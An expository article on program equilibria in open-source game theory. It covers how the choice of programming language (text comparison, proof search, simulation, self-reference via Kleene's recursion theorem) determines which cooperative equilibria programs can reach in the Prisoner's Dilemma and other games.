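# How the programming language shapes program equilibria

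## Program games and what a language decides

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them, and every program receives the others' source code before it acts. This lets players make conditional commitments, such as cooperating only with a program that will cooperate too, and these commitments can support bargains that fail in an ordinary one-shot game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. Tennenholtz named the solution concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He had in mind software agents that act for their users on the internet, such as bidding programs in online auctions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the model to human institutions, since one company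 can read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code.

In a program game, the language is the set of programs players may submit, together with the rules for running them. A very limited language allows only fixed actions. A richer one may let a program compare its text with the opponent's, search for mathematical proofs about the opponent, or run the opponent's code and use the result. The equilibria of a program game depend on what the language allows, and often on details that look minor.

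### Definitions

The base game is the ordinary game whose actions the programs choose. Write A(B) for the action that program A outputs when it receives the code of program B. If player 1 submits A and player 2 submits B, the resulting actions are A(B) and B(A), and the players collect the base game's payoffs for that pair. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another program while the other program stays the same. For player 1, with payoff function u, the condition is

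u(A(B), B(A)) ≥ u(A′(B), B(A′)) for every program A′ in the language,

and player 2 faces the matching condition. This is Nash equilibrium, the standard concept of a stable set of choices, with programs in place of actions. The replacement A′ occurs twice on the right-hand side. A player who switches programs changes their own action and also the text that the opponent's program reads, so the opponent's action may change as well. Everything new about program games comes from that second effect.

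A program that never stops produces no action, so a program game needs a rule for that case. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a language without loops, and he assigns a very bad payoff to malformed programs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, assumes either that all programs halt or that a program that fails to halt counts as playing some default action, such as defection. Cooper and colleagues leave payoffs undefined in that case and compare only programs that halt against each other. A program game must also specify how players can randomise. As Critch and colleagues point out, Tennenholtz lets a program randomise while it runs, whereas Kalai and his co-authors, in a related model from 2010, keep programs deterministic and let players randomise over which one to submit. Each convention helps determine which deviations are available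 to a player, so each can affect the equilibria.

### The running Prisoner's Dilemma

One Prisoner's Dilemma will serve for every language. Each player cooperates or defects, and a player's payoff is as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 0 |

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the same numbers in their experiments. They have a convenient structure: the opponent's cooperation is worth 3 to a player, and the player's own cooperation costs 1. If the player cooperates with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*, the player's expected payoff is therefore 3*q* − *p*. (The algebra for this game rests on the four payoffs alone and comes from no cited paper.)

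In the base game *q* does not depend on what the player does, so lowering *p* always raises the player's payoff and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In a program game *q* can depend on the player's program. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 − 1 = 2. A player who switches from it to a program that always defects gains 1 but loses three times the drop in the opponent's chance of cooperating. The switch therefore raises the player's payoff if that chance drops by less than one third, lowers it if the drop is larger, and makes no difference at exactly one third. The same ratio applies to partial defection, so a player who lowers their own chance of cooperating by 30 percentage points gains unless the opponent's falls by at least 10.

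The rule is easy to apply to deterministic programs, because the opponent's chance of cooperating either drops from 1 to 0 or stays the same. It becomes a real constraint when programs randomise or receive only an imperfect signal about one another.

The one-third threshold for abandoning mutual cooperation depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1 are those in the table above (2, 3, −1 and 0) with 1 added to each, so his thresholds apply here unchanged. The traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), raise the threshold to one half.

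### Minimax payoffs and folk theorems

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them, even when they respond as well as possible. In the running game, a player's best response to any *q* the opponent picks is to defect, which earns 3*q*. The opponent minimizes this by choosing *q* = 0, so each player's minimax payoff is 0.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some choice of actions, possibly random ones, produces it. Here the feasible pairs are those of the form (3*q* − *p*, 3*p* − *q*), which fill a parallelogram with corners at (2, 2), (3, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 3). Dropping every pair that gives either player less than 0 leaves a region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3).

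A folk theorem is a result that every feasible payoff at or above each player's minimax payoff is reached in some equilibrium. The name comes from repeated games, where such results circulated before anyone published them. Tennenholtz proved one for program games played once, using programs that compare texts and punish a mismatch. In the running game, it covers the whole four-sided region, including some very unequal payoffs. At the corner (0, 8/3), player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 1/3. Player 1 earns no more than under mutual defection, but cannot gain by switching programs if player 2's program responds to any switch by defecting with certainty.

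Cooper and colleagues distinguish payoffs that players can reach with independent random choices from payoffs that need a shared source of randomness, such as a coin both programs can see. In many games the shared coin makes more payoffs feasible. In the running example it adds nothing, because the payoff 3*q* − *p* depends only on each player's separate chance of cooperating. Cooper and colleagues call such payoffs additively separable, and they prove a folk theorem for games with these payoffs, using programs that run their opponents and share no coin. They also show that no such theorem holds for games in general. The running example is therefore an easy case, and some differences between languages appear only in other games.

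### From no reaction to full reaction

Suppose the language contains only CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Both programs ignore their input, so choosing a program is the same as choosing an action, and the equilibria are those of the base game.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a much weaker condition is enough to rule out cooperation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit and any action the player might want to take, the language also contains a program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent as the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody randomises over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. If a player's action in some program equilibrium were not a best reply to the opponent's action,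 the player could switch to a look-alike program that plays the best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same input and act as before, so the switch would be profitable, which contradicts equilibrium. In their example, the opponent can observe only how a program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, so a player can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and does anything on others.

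When programs can read the full text, no two different programs look the same, and this argument no longer applies. New equilibria may then appear, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game survives as a pair of constant programs. A constant program plays the same action against every opponent, so a player who switches programs can change only their own action, and in a Nash equilibrium no other action does better. In the running game, two DefectBots are therefore an equilibrium in every language that includes DefectBot, however sophisticated the language is and however much of each other's text the programs can read.

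DefectBot also guarantees a player at least 0, because it earns 3*q* against any opponent and *q* is never negative. A player who expects less than 0 can always switch to it, so no program equilibrium of the running game has payoffs outside the four-sided region. Languages differ in how much of that region their equilibria can reach. A language of constants reaches only the corner (0, 0), while Tennenholtz's text comparisons reach all of it.

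### What happens when a language grows

Suppose we add programs to a language without changing the actions that any two old programs play against each other. Then an equilibrium of the old language is also an equilibrium of the new one if and only if none of the added programs is a profitable deviation from it.

The proof depends on which deviations are profitable in the larger language. Old match-ups keep their outcomes, so the equilibrium pair gives the same payoffs in both languages, and deviating to an old program remains unprofitable. Only deviations to added programs could be profitable. The pair therefore remains an equilibrium if and only if no added program gives a deviating player a higher payoff.

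A Nash equilibrium of a larger game remains one in any smaller game that still contains it, because the smaller game offers no new ways to deviate. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (2025) lists this property among its axioms as "independence of irrelevant strategies" and credits earlier uses to Salonen, to Peleg and Tijs, and to Forgó. Showing that an equilibrium survives in a larger game is harder, and economists have studied this problem for contracts. Han (2007), in *Strongly robust equilibrium and competing-mechanism games*, gives conditions under which an equilibrium in simple contracts persists even when a party may deviate to any complex mechanism.

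In this small example, a language loses one cooperative equilibrium and gains another. Duclaux and colleagues used machine-checked proofs to work out the match-ups between the five programs. TitForTatBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself, and defects against DefectBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against TitForTatBot, which still cooperates with it. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Its results below hold when that limit is large enough. Each entry is the row program's payoff.

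| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | OBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With only the first three programs, two TitForTatBots are in equilibrium, because none of them earns more than 2 against TitForTatBot. Adding OBot, which earns 3 against TitForTatBot, removes that equilibrium and leaves a pair of DefectBots as the only pure equilibrium. If DupocBot is added too, two DupocBots form a new cooperative equilibrium, because no program earns more than 2 against DupocBot.

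Unlike TitForTatBot, DupocBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. A program earns 3 only by defecting against one that cooperates, so among deterministic programs, none can earn more than 2 against an unexploitable program. Mutual cooperation between two unexploitable programs therefore remains an equilibrium under every enlargement of the language that the comparison rule covers.

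The rule applies only when old programs still play the same actions against each other. A change in how programs are run, such as a longer time limit, can alter those actions.

Adding programs to a library can also leave the overall pattern of equilibria unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their count of equilibria for four nested libraries of seven, eight, ten and twelve programs, this time letting players randomise over programs. In all four, the equilibria fell into three connected groups, with mutual cooperation occurring with probability 1, 11/18 and 0. This is evidence only about those particular programs, and the OBot example shows that adding a single program can change the equilibria substantially.

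### Testing the text and testing the behaviour

A syntactic condition is a test on the text of the opponent's program. The standard example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A behavioural, or semantic, condition is a test on what the opponent's program does, whatever its text. An example is FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proof.

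Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium of the running game, and so are two FairBots, with a payoff of 2 for each player in both cases. The difference shows up when the players have not agreed on a program text in advance. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions defect against each other, although their programmers wanted the same thing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and the other in Python. An equilibrium is robust if cooperation continues when the opponent's program is written differently but behaves the same, and CliqueBot's equilibrium is not. Oesterheld paired programs that differ in method as well as wording: three search for proofs, and one usually runs its opponent and copies the result. With suitable settings,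 all four cooperate in every pairing, and none of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

Critch and colleagues fault Tennenholtz for inventing his own programming language, and they stress that their theorems hold whatever language the agents use, because a proof can be about any computer program. They mean language in the everyday sense, such as Python or C++. A program that searches for proofs can ignore differences in notation, but this requires a proof search to be available to the players, which depends on the language in the wider sense used here.

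Each language therefore raises four questions: what a program can test about its opponent, which payoffs equilibria can then reach, whether those equilibria survive a rewritten or unfamiliar opponent, and how much computation the programs need. CliqueBot and DupocBot have opposite strengths on the last two. CliqueBot only has to compare two files once, but it stops cooperating if a single comma in its opponent's code changes. DupocBot can still cooperate with a rewritten opponent, but the simple version that Critch and colleagues describe checks whether each string of symbols up to its length limit is a proof, and the number of such strings grows exponentially with the limit.

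## A loop-free language that can only compare texts

In 1945 John von Neumann pointed out that a computer program can serve both as a set of instructions and as a file to read. Tennenholtz built his language for program games on that observation. Its programs can use one another only as files, and can compare two files only to see whether they are identical.

### The grammar

The appendix to his paper defines every allowed program. A program can store an action in a variable, carry out an action with DO, and choose between two pieces of code with IF, THEN and ELSE. STOP ends the program, and semicolons and braces separate its parts. An action is a list of probabilities, one for each option in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DO(1, 0) cooperates, DO(0, 1) defects, and DO(1/2, 1/2) does each with probability 1/2.

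The test after IF checks whether two items are equal or unequal. The items can be actions, variables, player numbers or whole programs. P1 to Pn stand for the texts that the n players submitted. MY PROGRAM stands for the text of the program in which it appears, and MY INDEX for the number of the player who submitted that program. MY PROGRAM is a convenience. In a language that has no such name and supplies only the opponent's text, a program must use a self-referential trick to reconstruct its own text.

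Every program halts, because the grammar contains no loop, no backward jump and no command that runs another program. The computer therefore carries out each statement at most once, and comparing two finite files takes finite time.

A program could still halt without choosing anything, so Tennenholtz requires every branch to end in a DO with a definite action. A checker can confirm this by following the branches. A player who submits a malformed program gets a very bad payoff, so no player gains by switching to one. For languages with loops, he suggests requiring every program to reach a DO regardless of what the other programs are. He calls this straightforward, but in a general-purpose language no algorithm can check the requirement for every program.

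### Cooperation from identical files

Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 states that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Both players submit this file:

IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); STOP;

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) named this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to it.

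When both players submit CliqueBot, the test succeeds in both copies and each player earns 2. If player 2 submits any other file, the test in player 1's copy fails, so player 1's program defects. Player 2 then earns −*p*, where *p* is the probability that the new program cooperates. Since −*p* is at most 0, switching lowers player 2's payoff by at least 2.

### Any agreed outcome

Theorem 2 covers every base game with finitely many players and actions. The players agree in advance on an action for each of them, possibly a random one, and all submit the same file. The file stores the agreed actions and, for each player, the actions with which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff. With three players this takes nine assignments, three for the agreed actions and six for the punishments.

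Each copy then checks the other players' texts in numerical order. If it finds one that differs from MY PROGRAM, it carries out its part in punishing that player and stops. If all the texts match, it carries out its agreed action. The identical copies can act differently because MY INDEX has a different value in each. If two players deviate at once, any remaining copies punish the one with the lower number. Punishing one deviator is enough for a Nash equilibrium, which only has to deter a player who deviates alone.

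In the running Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is always defection, so a shorter file does the same job. Suppose the players agree that player 1 will cooperate for certain and player 2 with probability 1/2:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN
    IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(1/2, 1/2);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
STOP;
```

Player 1 earns 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 1/2, and player 2 earns 3 − 1/2 = 5/2. If either player submits a different file, the other's copy defects and the deviator earns at most 0. Player 1 would prefer mutual cooperation, which yields 2, but cannot reach it alone, because submitting CliqueBot would make the texts differ and both programs would defect. The theorem shows that a common file can sustain such an unequal outcome, but it does not explain how the players come to choose that file over a more equal one.

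Tennenholtz also states the converse, that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. His proof does not show this direction explicitly, but it follows from the grammar. Suppose a player switches to a file that matches nobody else's. The other programs can detect only that it matches nobody's, so their actions are the same whatever the file contains. The player can therefore submit a constant program that plays the best reply to those actions. By the definition of minimax, this earns at least the minimax payoff.

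With three or more players, a richer language can make punishments harsher. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and player 3 bets on one of the two. Player 3 loses 1 if both of the others choose the side of the bet, and otherwise loses nothing. When players 1 and 2 choose independently, the worst they can do to player 3 is to toss fair coins, which costs player 3 an average of 1/4 on either bet. If their programs could read the betting probabilities in player 3's file, both could choose the side that player 3 bets on more often. Every constant program would then lose at least 1/2 on average. Tennenholtz's language rules this out, so player 3 never loses more than 1/4 in equilibrium. (This example, like the other worked examples and derivations here, comes from no cited paper.)

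### Payoffs that need a shared coin

Tennenholtz counts a payoff as feasible only if the players can reach it by randomising independently. He notes that his construction uses no "convex hull" of programs, meaning that the players don't use a common lottery to average over different outcomes. This restriction makes no difference in the running example, but it does in a coordination game.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. If both choose the opera, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose football, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 2. If they choose differently, both earn 0. If both could see the same fair coin toss, they could use it to pick the event and earn 3/2 each on average. Without a shared coin, they must choose independently, and their average payoffs are equal only if they are as likely to both choose the opera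 as to both choose football. Each of these chances is then at most 1/4, so the best equal payoff is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, half of what the shared coin would give.

The players might try to replace a coin flip by each choosing at random between two versions of a file that differ by one semicolon. Both versions choose the opera if the two submitted texts match and football if they differ. Each outcome then occurs half the time, and both players average 3/2. But player 2 can submit a third version that matches neither of the others, so that both players always go to football and player 2 gets 2. A text comparison cannot distinguish this third version from a legitimate mismatch. Tennenholtz left such mixtures of programs for later study, and the model of Kalai and his co-authors allows them.

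A smaller difficulty is that a real computer stores the probabilities inside DO to limited precision. Tennenholtz notes that his results can be adapted to this. In the running game, the direction of rounding matters at the edge of the equilibrium region. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 should cooperate with probability 1/3, which gives player 1 exactly 0. With eight binary digits, the nearest value to 1/3 is 85/256, so player 1 would earn −1/256 and would do better with DefectBot. Rounding up to 86/256 gives player 1 1/128 and preserves the equilibrium.

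### What an equality test leaves out

In a two-player game, the grammar lets a program check only whether its opponent's text is the same as its own. A program could also compare a text with an action or a variable, but a valid program never equals either. For a given player number, each program therefore amounts to two actions, one to play against its own text and one to play against any other. CliqueBot, for example, treats DefectBot, CooperateBot and a copy of itself with an extra semicolon the same way.

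Two programs with different texts can therefore form a program equilibrium only if their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Suppose A and B are two such programs. A plays the same action against every text that differs from its own, so player 2 can replace B with a constant program that plays any action, adding a semicolon if necessary to keep its text different from A's, and player 1's action will not change. Player 2 can't gain from this switch in equilibrium, so B's action must already be a best reply to A's. The same reasoning applies to player 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so any program equilibrium with cooperation requires two identical texts.

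A Nash equilibrium in actions is necessary here but not sufficient, because a player can also copy the opponent's file. When CliqueBot meets DefectBot, both programs defect, which is the Nash equilibrium of the base game. But the pair is not a program equilibrium, because player 2 can replace DefectBot with a copy of CliqueBot and earn 2 instead of 0.

With three or more players, a program can also check whether two other players' texts match. A player whose file matches nobody else's can still change it undetected, so it must be a best reply. Suppose each of three players can give up 1 to give each of the others 3. Players 1 and 2 submit a shared file that cooperates if P1 = P2, and player 3 submits DefectBot. Players 1 and 2 get 2 each and would lose this by deviating, while player 3 gets 6. This is an equilibrium in which player 3 free-rides on the other two. The file from Theorem 2 would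 punish player 3, but players 1 and 2 need not choose it.

If conditions could not mention programs, IF could compare only actions, variables and player numbers. Every program would then do the same thing for a given player, whatever programs the other players submitted, so the program equilibria would be the Nash equilibria of the base game.

### One extra semicolon

The grammar allows a semicolon after any program, so a CliqueBot that ends in "STOP;;" is as valid as one that ends in "STOP;". The two versions treat every other program identically, but when they meet, each finds that the texts differ and defects, so both players earn 0 instead of 2. Neither player can fix this by copying the other's file, because they submit their files at the same time.

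The loss grows with the number of ways to write the program. If each player picks at random among N equivalent versions, the files match with probability 1/N and each player's expected payoff is 2/N. With ten places for an optional semicolon, there are 1,024 versions and the expected payoff is about 0.002. Choosing at random among the versions is itself an equilibrium, because every version does equally well and any other file earns at most 0. Theorem 1 therefore gives players a reason to keep using a file they have agreed on, but it doesn't help them agree on one.

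### Earlier versions of the program

CliqueBot is twenty years older than Tennenholtz's paper. LaVictoire and colleagues credit McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with finding it independently. McAfee wrote it as a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical theory of what can be computed, and Howard wrote it in BASIC. Although the two programs do the same thing, LaVictoire and colleagues point out that they would defect against each other even with an interpreter that could run both.

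Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, began from an older argument for cooperating in a single game, which LaVictoire and colleagues quote. On this argument, two completely rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Whether two people are similar enough for this is open to dispute, but two programs can settle the question by comparing their texts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) report in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach* that Howard's program prints "Same Program" when it receives a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise.

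In 1987 Binmore imagined players exchanging numerical encodings of their programs before a game, but he regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Oesterheld credits Rubinstein's 1998 book with a folk theorem based on programs of this kind, six years before Tennenholtz's.

### Recognising more than exact copies

A simple repair is to give each program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues reject this as brittle because the programmers must still anticipate one another. Tennenholtz's grammar also cannot express such a list, because a condition cannot contain the text of another program. Even in a language that allowed this, two programs could not quote each other in full, since each would have to be longer than the other.

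Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, replaced equality with a looser relation called kinship. His programs cooperate with every program related to them, provided that an algorithm can decide the relation. One possible relation is "the same text once all semicolons are removed", under which the two CliqueBots above would cooperate with each other. Nakayama proved that no such program can decide whether its opponent belongs to the set of all kinship-recognising programs under the same relation. He also proved that for each of them there is a program that cooperates with its kin and meets defection in return, which in the running game gives the cooperator −1 and the defector 3.

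Van der Hoek and his co-authors considered a test of behaviour instead: cooperate if the opponent's program means the same as one's own. They note that no algorithm can decide this for programs in general. The definition can also fail to determine whether two programs mean the same. Suppose two programs use this test and differ only by one semicolon. It is consistent to say that they have the same meaning and each cooperates with itself and the other, but also that they have different meanings and each cooperates only with itself.

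Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore switched to a language of decision trees whose branches carry conditions on what the players do. They call an outcome coherent if every player's conditions justify that player's choices. Two players who each cooperate exactly when the other does have two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one player copies the other while the other does the opposite, no outcome is coherent. Checking whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. LaVictoire and colleagues object that a rule with several coherent outcomes, or none, is not an algorithm that tells a player what to do.

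## Turing-complete programs and self-reference

Python, C++ and most other general-purpose languages are Turing-complete, which means that a program written in them can carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough time and memory. Suppose the players use such a language, and each program receives only the opponent's text, with no equivalent of Tennenholtz's MY PROGRAM. CliqueBot must compare the opponent's text with its own, but its file cannot contain a full copy of itself, because the file must also contain the code for the comparison and would therefore be longer than the copy.

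### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that there is always a way round this obstacle. His recursion theorem concerns computable functions, which are the functions that some program can calculate. Let g be any computable function that takes a program's text and a further input y. The theorem states that there is a program e such that, for every y,

e(y) = g(e, y).

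A programmer can therefore define g as if every program received its own text. The theorem guarantees that some ordinary program, given only y, behaves the same way.

For the proof, take any program p with two inputs, and let fill(p) be the program that results from fixing p's first input to be the text of p itself. Producing fill(p) is plain text editing, because it only means attaching a quoted copy of p to p. On input y, fill(p) computes p(p, y). Now let q be a program that takes p and y and computes g(fill(p), y). Setting e = fill(q) gives

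e(y) = q(q, y) = g(fill(q), y) = g(e, y).

For CliqueBot, let g(e, y) be "cooperate" if y = e and "defect" otherwise. The same construction takes three lines of Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\ndef act(opponent):\n    return "C" if opponent == s %% s else "D"\n'
def act(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == s % s else "D"
```

The first line stores a template. In the last line, the expression `s % s` puts a quoted copy of the template into the template's own gap, marked `%r`, and turns the double percent sign into a single one. The result is the complete text of the file, first line included. The template corresponds to q in the proof, and `s % s` to fill(q). Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine. (The code, worked examples and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

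Oesterheld gives his programs direct access to their own text and notes that quining would give the same results. Nakayama points out that the recursion theorem yields infinitely many solutions for each computable function g, so there are infinitely many CliqueBots.

### Two different files that accept each other

In Tennenholtz's language, two players with different files can only reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The recursion theorem removes that restriction. Let e take an extra input, a label of 1 or 2. Player 1 submits the file "run e with label 1" and player 2 submits "run e with label 2". Since e can reconstruct its own text, it can reconstruct both files, so each file can check that the opponent has submitted the other.

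The players can use this to reach the unequal agreement in which player 1 cooperates for certain and player 2 cooperates with probability 1/2. The payoffs and the punishment are the same as with Tennenholtz's common file. The label serves the same purpose as MY INDEX, and the two texts differ by one character.

### Between identical texts and identical behaviour

A program that can do any calculation on the opponent's text can also keep a list of acceptable texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another version of the paper by LaVictoire and colleagues, require every program on such a list to cooperate in return. A program whose list meets this condition is unexploitable.

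A list covers only the versions its programmer thought of, but a program can cover many more by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them. It might delete comments, rename variables in order of appearance and use the same spacing throughout. Two CliqueBots with this addition cooperate even if their programmers chose different variable names.

The conversion must never give the same standard form to two programs that behave differently. Python, for example, uses indentation to mark which lines belong to an `if`. Consider a program that contains these lines and then plays `move`:

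```python
move = "C"
if standard(opponent) != standard(own_text):
    count = 1
    move = "D"
```

If a player removes the indentation from the last line, the program always defects. Deleting all spaces converts both versions to the same standard form, so the original cooperates with the altered version and earns −1 while the altered version earns 3.

Nakayama avoids this danger by allowing kin to differ in only one way. He fixes a finite set of idle instructions, which have no effect on what a program does, and lets programmers add any number of them to the end of a program. Two programs are kin if they are identical once these instructions are stripped from their ends, which a program can check by comparing the texts. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that cooperates with exactly its kin, of which there are infinitely many.

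Nakayama's padding and a careful standard form both accept some programs whose texts differ, but they accept only programs that behave alike, and not all of those. Suppose a program X uses one of these comparisons, and another programmer writes a program Y that contains X's text and uses the same comparison to check whether its opponent matches X. Y treats every opponent as X does, but X defects against Y because their texts do not match under that comparison.

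A Turing-complete language also lets a program run its opponent, because the program can contain an interpreter that executes the text of any program on a given input. This tests the opponent's behaviour directly, but only on the inputs tried. Opponents that behave alike always get the same result, even if their code differs, but so may opponents that behave differently on other inputs.

### Why no test recognises every equivalent program

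The ideal test would accept exactly the opponents that behave as one's own program does, but Rice's theorem rules it out. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on its text, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program that always halts can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Let X be a program that always halts. The recursion theorem gives a short proof that no always-halting test can return "yes" for exactly those programs that play the same action as X against every opponent. Suppose T is such a test. By the theorem, there is a program e that reconstructs its own text and runs T on it. If T returns "yes", e plays the opposite of X's action. If T returns "no", e plays the same action as X. T is wrong about e in both cases.

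Restricting the game to programs that halt doesn't help, because e halts whenever T and X do. A wrong "yes" can mean cooperating with a defector, so a cautious player will want a test that never returns one. Such a test must return "no" for e, so it rejects a program that behaves exactly like X. The player can add e to a list of exceptions, but that creates a new test, and the same construction produces another program that the new test wrongly rejects.

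Nakayama adds that no program can list all the kinship-recognising programs, or all the programs that are not. Recognising kinship-recognising programs is therefore harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. For the halting problem, a program can list all the cases that stop by running every case in parallel.

A program also cannot decide in general whether its opponent will cooperate. For any always-halting program X, another player can write an opponent that runs X on the opponent's own source code and plays the opposite action. So X cannot cooperate with exactly the opponents that cooperate with it. In the running game, this failure need not lower X's payoff, because if X defects against this opponent, the opponent cooperates and X earns 3.

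### Two programs that run each other

CopyBot runs its opponent on CopyBot's text and copies the resulting action. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects against any program that is not a copy of itself.

When two CopyBots play each other, neither finishes. If the first one finished after n steps, those steps would include a complete run of the second, which would include a complete n-step run of the first. At least one step lies outside that inner run, so n would have to be greater than n. The same argument applies to any two programs that each run the other to the end, and Barasz and colleagues mention this regress as the reason for trying something other than simulation.

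The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes the difficulty as a loop in the flow of information and compares cases in which each program's output depends on the other's. Like the conditions that van der Hoek and colleagues studied, such a loop may have several consistent solutions or none, and simulation gives no way to choose among them.

A time limit makes the programs stop, but the outcome can then depend on what they do when time runs out. Suppose CopyBot simulates its opponent for at most a million steps. Against a copy of itself it always runs out of time, because the copy needs more than a million steps to finish its own simulation. If CopyBot defects on timeout, both copies earn 0. If it cooperates on timeout, both earn 2, but an opponent can waste a million steps and then defect, which earns the opponent 3 and leaves CopyBot with −1. Programs can also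 avoid endless simulation by ending it at random or by proving what the opponent will do instead of running it.

### Which programs to admit

Instead of assigning a default action to programs that never halt, a program game may admit only programs that halt against every opponent. In a Turing-complete language, no checker can enforce this rule. For any program P, one can write a program Q that ignores its opponent, runs P and then cooperates. Q halts against every opponent exactly when P halts, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

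The organisers could instead use a language whose form guarantees halting, for example one that fixes each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts. Programs in that language can still reconstruct their own text, keep lists and convert texts to a standard form. But no program in it can run every other program in the language on every input, so a language designer has to give up either guaranteed halting or unrestricted simulation. If one could run them all, a small change would give a program Z that runs its opponent on the opponent's own text and plays the opposite action. Against a copy of itself, Z would have to play the opposite of its own action, which is impossible.

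### No program is best against every opponent

Barasz and colleagues give a short argument that no program X does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. Let Y cooperate with every program except X. Y needs only a copy of X's text to recognize X. In the running game, X earns at most 0 against Y, while DefectBot earns 3. If X is DefectBot itself, a DefectBot with an extra blank line earns 3 because its text differs from X's.

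Faster computers or better reasoning wouldn't help X, because Y responds to X's text, not to what X computes. Even Tennenholtz's language, in which Y cannot be written, has no best program. This is because only an exact copy of a CliqueBot earns 2 against it, and no program can be an exact copy of two different CliqueBots.

One can fairly object that nobody has a reason to submit Y. A sensible notion of "best" therefore requires some view of which opponents are likely. If a player faces a finite list of deterministic opponents with known probabilities, some deterministic program does best on average, since only finitely many combinations of results are possible.

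### Players as Turing machines

In the late 1980s, economists used Turing machines, a mathematical model of computers, to study whether a machine could be a perfectly rational player. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) considered machines that each try to simulate the other's reasoning, and took the resulting regress as evidence that no machine can be perfectly rational. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he also argued that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's mistakes, which requires more than assuming that the opponent reasons the same way.

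In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This still holds if all the machines are optimisers. He attributes the result to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational.

In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 submits a deterministic program X that always halts, player 2 can submit a program Y that runs X on Y's text and shows the opposite of X's output. X then loses, although showing the other side would have won against the coin that Y showed. Tossing a fair coin would protect player 1 from certain loss, but it isn't a best reply to a program that always shows heads.

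The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such problem, because defection is the best reply to either action. DefectBot therefore always plays the best reply, yet it earns 0 against CliqueBot, where a copy of CliqueBot would earn 2. So a program that always plays the best reply can still be a poor one to submit. Binmore's view that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational makes sense if rationality means choosing the best action, but it does not carry over to choosing a program.

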